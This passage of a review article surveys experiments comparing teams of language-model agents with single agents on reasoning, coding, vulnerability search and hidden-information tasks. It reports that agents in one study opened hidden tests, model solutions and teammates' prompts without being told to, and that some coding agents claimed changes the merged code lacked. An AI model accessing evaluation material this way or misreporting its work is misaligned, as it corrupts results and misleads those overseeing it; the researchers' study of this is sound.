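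The chain of agents did beat the single agent when the researchers masked or replaced 70% of the text. According to an appendix to the paper, that text was the model's own reasoning, damaged just before it wrote its answer, and the question stayed intact. The result therefore applies to an agent whose reasoning has been garbled, and doesn't show that a team is better at reading a messy document. After its reasoning is damaged, each agent in the chain writes a short output and the next agent starts from that, which may keep errors from spreading. When the researchers deleted 70% of the reasoning instead, the single agent kept a small lead. They ran these tests with only one model and one budget.

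Passing messages can also lose a correct answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right. The single agent did the same on nine of the 72 questions that only the chain got right.

Discussion did more damage in *Do More Agents Help?*, a study by Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026). They compared the first agent's answer with the team's final one on 371 school maths problems that a team called ChatEval had discussed. The team turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only six.

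### Six published team designs

Fu and colleagues rebuilt six published designs, including ChatEval, on a shared platform called BenchAgent and compared them with a single agent. All of them ran on GPT-4.1. The main comparison used ten tests of maths, reading, coding and other skills, with 3,302 questions and three runs. The researchers also ran each system once on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve searching for information and opening files.

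| System | Accuracy on the ten tests | Tokens per question on the ten tests | Accuracy on GAIA |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent on the ten tests, and it did so in all three runs. The budgets were only loosely equal, because each call to an agent had the same step limit but a system could make as many calls as its design required. ChatEval used over four times as many tokens as the single agent and still did worse overall. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many as the single agent, which may partly explain why they did worse.

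About two thirds of EvoAgent's gain comes from one of the ten tests, a collection of reasoning puzzles on which accuracy rose from 78% to 95%. On the other nine together, the gain is about 1.2 points. EvoAgent also searches for better prompts for its agents, but the single agent had no such search. To find out whether the prompts or the teamwork made the difference, researchers would have to let the single agent improve its prompt too. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) does this with a small model on household and shopping tasks. Both sides were allowed the same number of model calls, and the team did not beat the single agent.

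On GAIA, by contrast, three of the six teams beat the single agent. Jarvis solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62 while using 28% fewer tokens. These results come from a single run, though, and when Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. Jarvis works in fixed stages, from planning to writing the response, and perhaps one agent could follow the same stages just as well. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) includes a control for this possibility on customer-service tasks, in which one agent goes through the team's cycle of planning and review in its own context, with the same token budget.

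Fu and colleagues also ran a Claude Code workflow with GPT-4.1 on GAIA, and it solved 67% of the tasks with about a sixth of Jarvis's tokens. The workflow created agents that sent each other messages, but it ran on different software with different limits, so the experiment doesn't show that teamwork caused its lead. The result suggests that the software around the agents can matter more than the number of agents.

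### The search for software vulnerabilities

Each question in the tests so far has a known answer, but a search for software flaws has no fixed end. A team can usually find more by looking longer, so the useful measure is the cost per finding. The table gives this cost for Anthropic's swarm of 45 agents and for the independent agents.

| | Findings | Tokens | Tokens per finding |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
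| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Swarm, everywhere | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |
| Swarm, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | 203,000 |

The last row counts only the swarm's findings in the core code, about half of its total, because the independent agents had to search there. It still includes all 27 million tokens the swarm used, and Anthropic doesn't report how many went to code outside the core. If half did, the swarm would again have used about 102,000 tokens per finding in the core.

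Even at 203,000 tokens per finding, the swarm appears to use about a third fewer tokens per finding than the independent agents, yet Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. That is reasonable, because the independent agents' 21 findings are too few for a precise estimate. If flaws turn up at random, a count of 21 is compatible with a true average from 13 to 32, or between 200,000 and 500,000 tokens per finding. The swarm's figure is just inside that range.

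Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of findings, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the independent agents add less to the swarm's findings than the swarm adds to theirs. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and found nine flaws that the swarm had missed. The swarm was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with another 6.5 million tokens it would probably have found about 64 more, half of them in the core code. Someone who has already run the swarm and wants more findings might do better to keep it running than to add independent agents.

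None of this isolates the value of the forum, because the swarm's agents built their own tools, specialised in certain types of flaw, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. A run with 45 agents that have the same prompt and freedom but no forum would show how much of this depends on talking. The task is also easy to share, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work, as a mistake might in a team that builds one program together.

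### Developers' own figures

The best-known figure from a developer is for Anthropic's 2025 research system, which Meiklejohn lists as gaining about 90% over a single agent. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% of questions answered correctly, or from 40% to 76%. To use no more tokens per correct answer than the single agent, the team could use at most 1.9 times as many tokens in total. It probably used more, since Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the budgets were at least roughly matched, the best team gained only 9% on web research. The models and questions differed, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a larger budget may contribute.

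A developer that reports on its own product also chooses the questions and the single agent used for comparison, and it can withhold a disappointing result. The 90% figure may still be accurate, and a team would be expected to do well at searching widely for information. But outsiders can judge such a figure only if the developer also publishes the token counts and the conditions. Anthropic published both for the vulnerability search, and its post includes the correction that removes most of the swarm's lead.

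Academic comparisons can have the same weakness. In *ST-Bench* (2026), nine out of ten team workflows beat GPT-5 on 492 questions about scientific data, and the best scored 32.0 points to GPT-5's 11.0. But the researchers had trained the workflows for these tasks, while GPT-5 appears to have had only one turn to answer. The teams gained mainly by producing a plausible number more often. Among plausible answers, the best team met about the same share of the targets as GPT-5. *PACE* (2026) classes isolated reports of gains from teamwork as untested hypotheses if they lack matched resources or a comparison with agents that don't communicate.

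## Experiments on teams that share a codebase or a long task

When several agents write one program, their changes have to work together, unlike when agents search for vulnerabilities. Two changes that are correct on their own can fail when combined. Researchers have seen this with pairs of agents and with larger teams, often after the agents had discussed the code that failed.

### Two agents, two features

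*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software projects. Each agent adds one feature to the same program and sees only the description of its own. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run tests that experienced programmers wrote for each feature. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both sets of tests. All the features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the programmers' own solutions to the two features conflict when merged.

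One task uses Jinja, a tool that fills templates with data. Its `groupby` function groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, off by default. The other had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the short block of code that defines the function's inputs, so the agents couldn't work on different parts of the file.

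The two agents exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words, almost all of them about which lines each would edit. To prevent a conflict, the second agent decided to add both options itself, but it announced the first option with the wrong default value. Neither agent noticed, and the pair failed. According to Khatua and colleagues, a single message with the exact default value would have prevented this.

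For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative loss |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Different summaries of this experiment give different numbers. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30%, while the CooperBench documentation gives a success rate of 25% and a loss of roughly 50%. The 25% is the approximate success rate of pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 50% is a generous rounding of their loss relative to the single agent. The 30% is harder to explain, because the five relative losses average 43%. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues changed it to "at least 30%", which fits the counts.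 The best short description is in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), where one of the researchers says the best agents lose "nearly half their capability" in pairs.

Neither a lack of computing power nor the difficulty of the code explains the loss. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take more in total than one agent, and raising the limit didn't improve the results. According to the later version, the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

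The rules in the original experiment were stricter than those of most software teams, because the agents couldn't see each other's code or test the combined program before the end. But human pairs working under the same rules solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for the agents.

The researchers also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this fall would be expected because more features have to work. If features succeed independently, the pairs' result implies that each works about 83% of the time, so three would all work in 57% of cases and four in 47%. The actual success rates were lower, so coordination probably got worse.

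### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without messages and found almost the same success rates, even though agents that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes affect the same block of code and the software can't automatically choose which to keep.

Fewer conflicts didn't mean more success, partly because the researchers tried to resolve conflicts before scoring the results. If an ordinary merge failed, they tried keeping both agents' text, and if that failed too, they used a small language model to try to resolve the conflict.

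| Model | After an ordinary merge, no messages | After an ordinary merge, with messages | After repairs, no messages | After repairs, with messages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

With ordinary merging, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half. The repairs erased this advantage by fixing many of the same conflicts for pairs that hadn't talked. A team without such a repair step may therefore gain more from messages than the main result suggests. But the messages did nothing to prevent the failures that remained after the repairs, such as the wrong default in Jinja.

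When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29% of attempts ended in a merge conflict, compared with 52% of other attempts. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. These are only correlations, though the link between early planning and fewer conflicts held at nearly every level of difficulty.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into three groups:

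- Expectations (42%): an agent said clearly what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it weren't.
- Commitments (32%): an agent didn't do what it had promised. In one case, it reported adding two settings to a piece of code, but the merged program had only one.
- Communication (26%): the agents didn't exchange the information they needed. One asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

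With only 50 attempts, each share could be off by up to 14 percentage points, so the order of the groups is uncertain. Still, in the largest group, the partner received the information intact, but it made no difference. In an exchange quoted by Stanford HAI, one agent warned its partner that they would have a conflict if the partner also added a certain piece of code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

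Broken commitments are closer to distortion, because they leave the partner with a false belief about the code. Nothing in the experiment shows that the agents meant to mislead. Since they couldn't see each other's copies of the code, neither could check a claim such as "I've added both settings". Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant lines into their messages, which would give the partner the exact code to work from.

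### Where two agents' parts meet

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, found a similar failure in larger teams. They ran teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on small programming tasks 1,902 times and logged the messages the agents sent and the files they read or wrote. In one kind of task, the researchers split a program's description into four parts and gave the parts to different agents. In the other, the program was a chain of steps, and each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps.

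One chain calculated invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs, but teams of eight failed all ten, always because of rounding. The instructions for the seventh step were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for the eighth were to round everything at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and saw both instructions. In the teams of eight, the two steps went to different agents, who each had only one of the instructions. These agents discussed rounding in every run but did not agree on how to do it.

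The teams of eight also sent more messages than the teams of four, so the problem wasn't a lack of communication. Giving both steps to the same agent avoided the problem altogether, which suggests dividing a program at points where few decisions affect both sides.

### How messages grow with the team

In the experiments, the number of messages grew steeply with team size at first and then stopped growing. If every agent talks to every other, the number should grow roughly with the square of the team's size, because n agents form n(n − 1) pairs of sender and receiver.

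| Messages per run | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Description split into four parts | 6.1 | 28.5 | 71.3 | not tested |
| Chain of 16 steps | not tested | 21.4 | 47.0 | 46.8 |

Much of the early growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. In the first row, messages per pair fell from about three in teams of two to 1.3 in teams of eight. The description had only four parts, so half of the agents in the teams of eight also had none. These agents sent 62% of all messages in this task's eight-agent runs, mostly because they had to ask the others for everything.

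Teams of 16 agents sent most of their messages to everyone, whereas smaller teams wrote more to individuals. Teams of eight sent about 35 messages to individuals and 12 to the whole team, which makes roughly 120 deliveries. Teams of 16 sent about as many messages, 12 to individuals and 34 to everyone, but these made about 520 deliveries. Every agent that receives a message has to read it, so agents in the larger teams read over four times as many messages in total. Destefanis and Aste conclude that the messaging overhead of adding agents falls to zero at this team size, which is true of the number of messages sent but not the number read.

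The counts also vary widely between identical experiments. Destefanis and Aste ran many of their configurations in two batches with the same model and prompts. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. The chain tasks gave much more consistent results, probably because they leave agents less freedom in how to organise the work.

### Shared files and coordinators

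An agent can write a fact once in a shared file, and any number of teammates can read it. Destefanis and Aste compared teams that could choose to use such files with teams that had to use them for all coordination. When the description was split into parts, the requirement cut the tokens that agents wrote by about 25% in teams of four and 42% in teams of eight. At list prices, the 42% cut would reduce the cost of this output from about $4.30 to $2.50 per run. The requirement also reduced the amount of text the agents reread.

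On the chain tasks, the same requirement increased the tokens written by 17% in teams of four and 10% in teams of eight. These teams were already passing their work in files, so the requirement only added more files. With 16 agents, token use rose from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and the team succeeded every time with or without the requirement. Whether to require shared files therefore depends on how much agents would otherwise repeat in messages.

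Destefanis and Aste also tested whether a team does better when one agent coordinates it. They expected this to help most when the agents have to settle a disagreement. In some runs, two agents received contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items is valid, and the tests accepted only one. In a set of reruns with eight agents, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 69 of 93 runs and teams without one in 69 of 91.

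But only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned the role. The other agents weren't told to report to it or accept its decisions, and messages weren't concentrated on it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of giving one agent a title, which is a much weaker arrangement than having an orchestrator hand out all the work. Success is also a rough measure of how well a team settles disagreements, because a team that quickly agreed on the wrong rule failed too.

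Destefanis and Aste needed the reruns because agents in the main experiment had found the hidden tests. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the model solution in 77, although no prompt told them to look. For the reruns, the researchers replaced the tests and the other agents' prompts with decoys. An agent opened the decoy tests in 80% of these runs and the decoy of a teammate's prompt in 66%. The results on coordinators and shared files still held in the reruns. But agents had read teammates' real prompts in at least 129 runs of the main experiment, so they didn't need to ask for what those prompts contained. The message counts therefore probably miss some of the information that passed between agents.

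### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic used much larger groups in its game-building experiment, the one in which many agents picked the same branch name. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models with three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, one specified the teams, and one made a single agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

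The prompts made little difference. This strengthens the evidence on coordinators, because here all the agents knew who was in charge. The games were poor in every case. They were hard to understand and ran at the wrong speed for people.

One of Anthropic's two measures of coordination was the *merge fraction*, the share of the agents' *pull requests* that had become part of the program by the end. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code that someone has to accept before it becomes part of the program. A low merge fraction means that much of the swarm's work was wasted.

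*Code sharing* measures how far agents work on the same files. If an agent wrote a share p of a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − p, the share that others wrote. Its overall score is an average in which each file has weight p:

code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.16)/1.2, or 0.13. An agent that wrote 20% of each of two files scores 0.32/0.4, or 0.8. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

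The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but in swarms of 80 agents they left most of their 876 and 980 pull requests open. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its changes while also sharing files to a fair extent. Code sharing was low for all the models, so Sonnet 5's score was high only by comparison.

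These measures don't show which swarm worked best. Keeping to separate files is often good practice in human teams, and a swarm can raise its merge fraction by proposing only safe changes. None of the games was good, so their quality isn't evidence that sharing files helped Sonnet 5's swarms. Anthropic also doesn't report how a single agent would have done with the same 12 hours or number of tokens. The experiment shows that how agents coordinate can change a lot between versions of a model, so the CooperBench results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to newer models.

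### Long tasks that need several agents

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed 100 tasks that no single agent can complete, unlike the experiments on code, where one agent could in principle do all the work. The tasks take place in an online role-playing game and involve 3 to 20 characters, each controlled by its own agent. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, another character smelts them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent takes one action per round, and the maximum number of rounds ranges from 25 to 55 depending on the task. Sending a chat message counts as an action, so an agent can't send a message and do something else in the same round.

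Teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents completed 52% of the tasks, compared with 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for GPT-5 Mini and 20% for DeepSeek R1-70B. These are small or older models, so stronger ones might do much better. Tasks that require close timing between agents were the hardest, with an average success rate of 12%.

Shu and colleagues also estimated what share of actions contributed to the result. They started from the action that completed the task and worked backwards, asking a language model which earlier actions had made it possible. In one example, 12 of 27 actions (44%) had contributed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average over all tasks was 32%, and they concluded that less than a third of what the agents do is useful.

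The average of 0.32 understates how well the successful teams worked, because it counts every failed task as zero. Since 48% of the tasks failed, the average over the successful ones is 0.32/0.52, or about 62%. The same calculation gives 57–65% for the other three models. Successful teams wasted some effort, but most of their work served the goal.

AgentWorld has no single-agent baseline, so it can't distinguish poor coordination from poor play. An agent might fail to deliver iron because it misunderstood a message, or because it doesn't know how to smelt. A baseline could have a single instance control all the characters and see everything they see. If that instance also completed only half of the tasks, poor communication would be an unlikely explanation for the failures.

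### Messages that arrive during the work

Agents often read their messages only when they stop working, which may be too late for the messages to help. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a background program waits for messages and shows them to the agent between steps. They used 124 questions about large software projects. To answer one, an agent usually has to run the software and trace what happens across many files, but it is not allowed to change the code.

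Ren and colleagues built up their system of four Claude Code agents in stages, with two different models.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| One agent, best of six runs | 37.9% | 31.4% |
| Four agents that divide the question and work separately | 39.5% | 31.4% |
| The same, with joint planning and review | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| The same, with messages during the work | 62.1% | 50.8% |

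The last step adds 10.5 percentage points with Opus 4.6 and 11.3 with DeepSeek. Without it, agents don't communicate between agreeing on a plan and the review, so one agent's discovery can't change what a teammate is doing. The gain was largest for questions about a program's overall design, where one agent's findings are most likely to matter to another. On those questions, simply dividing the work had led to slightly fewer correct answers than using one agent. Each arrangement ran only once per question, but the gain appeared with both models and was statistically significant.

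The evidence that the whole team beats a single agent with the same budget is weaker. With Opus 4.6, the full system cost $19.45 per question, more than six times as much as one agent. The researchers therefore let a single agent answer every question six times, at a cost of $17.76, and reported the best of the six runs. This is a poor use of the extra money because an answer counts as correct only if it contains every fact on a list of about 12. The team could combine facts that different agents had found, while the single agent's six answers stayed separate even if together they contained the whole list. A better comparison would let one agent merge its six answers and check the result for gaps. Ren and several co-authors also work at Coral AI Labs and were testing their own system, so an independent replication would be valuable.

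Timely delivery can't fully explain the team's success, because messages in CooperBench also reached the other agent by its next step but didn't raise the final success rate. The agents in AgentRadio had an easier job in one respect, because they only read the code and never had to make changes fit together. They also all had to approve the combined answer before one of them submitted it, whereas the original CooperBench pairs never saw the merged program. Letting such pairs run the merged program and fix it before finishing would show how much of the loss comes from the missing final check.

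## Experiments in which each agent holds part of the facts

Coding agents can often find what a teammate forgot to mention by reading the code. To test whether agents pass on what they know, researchers therefore give each agent facts that the others can't see. In most of these experiments the agents are honest and have the shared goal of choosing correctly, but many groups still choose wrongly.

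A fact can get lost in four ways:

- Not acquired: no agent looks it up, although one could have.
- Not said: an agent has the fact in its context but leaves it out of its messages.
- Altered in summary: an agent rewrites a message for the next agent and drops or changes the fact.
- Not used: the fact reaches the agent that decides but doesn't affect the decision.

### How a group can talk itself into the wrong choice

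Psychologists devised *hidden profile* tasks in the 1980s to study human groups. In these tasks, the facts that every member has favour the wrong option, while the facts that only one member has favour the right one.

Suppose four agents choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and every fact counts equally. All four agents know five facts in favour of Alder and two in favour of Birch. Each agent also knows one more fact in favour of Birch that the others don't. Birch is the better choice by six facts to five, but each agent starts out knowing five for Alder and three for Birch.

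The table gives the count each agent sees, with Alder first, after some of the agents have stated their private facts.

| Private facts stated | Agents that stated theirs | Agents that didn't |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | none | 5–3 |
| 1 | 5–3 | 5–4 |
| 2 | 5–4 | 5–5 |
| 3 | 5–5 | 5–6 |
| 4 | 5–6 | none |

Even if two of the four agents share their private facts, nobody has a reason to prefer Birch. If each agent has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a shared fact comes up in 94% of discussions, because four agents could mention it, but a private fact comes up in only half. At most two private facts come up in 69% of discussions, and all four in only 6%. The agents may also start by announcing their preferences. Four votes for Alder look like strong support, although they all rest on the same five facts.

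*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tests a hiring panel with facts of this kind. The prompt tells the agents that every finding has equal weight and that the candidate with more findings is stronger, so a wrong choice can't come from a disagreement about which facts matter.

### Misled or just guessing

Anthropic tested groups of four Claude agents on hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent holds part of the facts. The agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

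A group that chose by coin toss would be right in about half of the episodes, and over 400 episodes luck would rarely move this by more than five percentage points. Groups that score 17% therefore do worse than guessing. The shared facts lead them to the wrong option, and discussion doesn't correct the mistake.

The comparison with 50% assumes that the agents end up voting together. Anthropic counts an episode as correct only if the better option gets a majority, which takes at least three of the four votes. If each agent voted independently at random, that would happen only 31% of the time. A score of 17% is well below both figures, but 36% is below chance only if the agents usually agreed. They probably did, since Anthropic compares the results to human discussions that converge on what everyone already knows.

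Groups can also fail to combine what they know without being misled. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had agents with private information trade in a market, where the final price should reflect everything they know together. In markets of medium difficulty, newer models succeeded in all 144 markets, compared with 69% for older models. In the hardest markets, the newer models succeeded 17% of the time, slightly less often than the older ones. Two thirds of those markets ended at a price near 0.5, which gives no information about the answer. The traders were competing rather than working as a team, but the results suggest that better models may replace confident mistakes with indecision before they learn to combine what they know.

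### Facts that nobody says

According to Anthropic, agents in a hidden profile either never volunteer their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Anthropic doesn't report how often each failure occurs. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran experiments that help to separate the two. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. On average, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

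In one task, four agents decide where to send people during a disaster. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations, East Town and West City, look better. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving only North Hill, which people can reach by its driveway. An agent that knows only about the truck has little reason to mention it, because the truck matters only when combined with the fire.

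People also find it hard to combine facts that are split among them. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 groups went from 0.8% to 23.3%, while single agents with all the facts scored 73.3%. For people, discussion closed about half of the gap between the group's initial score and the score with all the facts. For GPT-4.1, it closed about a third.

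To find out where the facts get lost, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary agent that summarises what the others disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| In stages: each agent gives one or two facts and a reason against the favourite, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
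| With all of an agent's facts added to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the software made every agent disclose all its facts, the groups nearly always chose correctly. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the errors came from facts that no agent shared. Telling the agents in their prompts to share all their information worked less well. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 groups given this instruction chose correctly only 46.7% of the time.

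The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the table, ordinary groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% and those of GPT-4.1 scored 3.7%. Across all of HiddenBench, such groups scored 55% and about 34% respectively, even though the researchers chose 15 of the table's 18 tasks at random. They also built most of HiddenBench by generating tasks and keeping those that GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them, so the tasks are harder for groups than ordinary decisions would be.

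Full disclosure is also practical only when there isn't much to disclose. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes one agent with an error code and another with the manual. The agent with the manual can ask for the code and send back only the relevant entry. If it can't ask and can send only one message, it has to cover every code its partner might have.

Agents may also lose more of the facts they share when the task is larger. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents that each held part of a data set worked out sensible ways to communicate, but often failed to compute the right answer from what they exchanged. That is much harder than combining a dozen short facts about an evacuation.

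### The Flag Game

A larger group has more facts to pool, so it should do better if its members share them. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) tested this by giving each agent a small piece of a picture of a national flag and asking the group to name the country. A red and white piece of Yemen's flag could also come from Austria's, but a piece with black in it could not.

In the basic version, the software repeatedly picks one agent to send its guess to another. The receiver can remember up to eight messages. Accuracy is the average share of agents that name the right country at the end. With GPT-4o agents, accuracy rose as group size increased to 16, then fell in larger groups. Engelland (2026) reports in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* that the experiments covered groups of 4 to 128 agents and that the researchers had expected accuracy to level off.

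Small groups more often agreed on the wrong country, while large groups more often split, with at least a quarter of the agents supporting each of two countries. In one example, a group of four didn't have enough evidence to recognise the French flag, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a simple model. Some agents get a piece that points clearly to the right country, some get one that points clearly to a rival, and the rest get an ambiguous piece and tend to copy what they hear. If each agent has a probability a of getting a certain kind of piece, the probability that nobody in a group of N gets one is

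(1 − a)ᴺ

In one example, the chance (a) that an agent has clear evidence is about 29% for the right country and 16% for the rival. A group of four then has a 25% chance of having no agent with clear evidence for the right country and a 50% chance of having none for the rival. In a group of 16, these chances fall to 0.4% and 6%. A large group will almost certainly contain agents with clear evidence for each country. Those agents don't change their minds, so the undecided agents keep hearing both answers.

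This explains the splits better than the fall in accuracy. If undecided agents copied without bias, average accuracy in the model would keep rising with group size as long as the right country had more evidence. Accuracy peaks in the model only after the researchers add a bias to the copying, and they chose the settings so that the model's output would resemble the results. In Engelland's article, Pavlova suggests that agents in a large group mostly talk to those who already agree with them. That may happen in other groups, but in the basic game the agents don't choose their partners.

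Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. If the right answer is France and 60% of the agents name it, the group scores 60%, but a majority vote would get the answer right. GPT-4o is an old model, so accuracy with newer models might peak at a different group size or not at all.

An agent in this game can also fail to use a fact it holds. Pavlova and Tanaka gave an agent a piece that fits only one country and filled its memory with messages naming another. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mostly kept to what they saw, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up the right answer as the contrary messages accumulated. Following the others would have been reasonable if the piece had been ambiguous.

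Instructions can change how agents weigh such messages. In a version where every agent saw all the current guesses, prompts about how to treat other agents' reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. But when agents talked in pairs, encouraging them too strongly to rely on each other made results worse, because it also spread wrong guesses.

### Facts that cost something to find

In the experiments so far, agents get their facts without giving anything up. In Malenfant's game, however, an agent must give up its own reward, and usually pay a fee, to learn about a teammate's unsafe option. It can then post a warning on a shared board before the teammate chooses. Malenfant separately records whether the agent gave up its reward to learn about the option, whether it posted a correct warning, and whether the teammate acted on the warning.

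Two agents that do only their own tasks earn an average of 0.35 each. If both pay for the information, warn each other and choose correctly, they earn 0.65 minus the fee. Paying is therefore better for the team as long as the fee is below 0.30.

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this pattern. It paid 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. With no fee, Claude Opus 4.8 always asked for the information and its teams succeeded 93% of the time, so they rarely failed at passing the facts on or using them. At a fee of 0.40, Opus 4.8 paid 13% of the time and no team succeeded, which was the sensible result at that price.

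Claude Fable 5 often failed to get its facts at the start. It asked for the information 56% of the time when there was no fee and 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, even though the team would still have gained from paying. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the fee. In the experiment that varied the agent's share of the team's reward, however, Fable 5 paid almost every time. That may be because a scripted partner guaranteed that paying would make the team succeed, whereas in this experiment success also depended on what another model did. An agent's willingness to pay in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict its willingness in another.

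Malenfant optimised the agents' prompts with a method that rewards them for getting and sharing information only if this improves the outcome. Opus 4.8 and Muse Spark 1.1 then completed all the steps almost every time, but three small open models, from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, still had difficulty using the warnings they received. A single score for team success would not have distinguished their problem from Fable 5's, which needs a different remedy.

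### What survives a handoff

Even if an agent says everything it knows, its message may weaken if it has to pass through other agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the simplest case, in which every handoff multiplies the strength of a signal by the same factor γ, so γᴸ of it is left after L handoffs. If each handoff preserves 95% of the signal, about 74% is left after six handoffs and less than 1% after a hundred.

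How much information real agents lose depends on the model and its instructions. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents pass on work briefs containing 12 facts, such as deadlines and who was responsible for what. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to pass on the complete brief. After six handoffs, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format. It kept all of them when told to write plain text and copy names and numbers exactly. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61–82%.

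Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there at the end of 83–100% of them, depending on the format. The agents had no other information that could have exposed the error.

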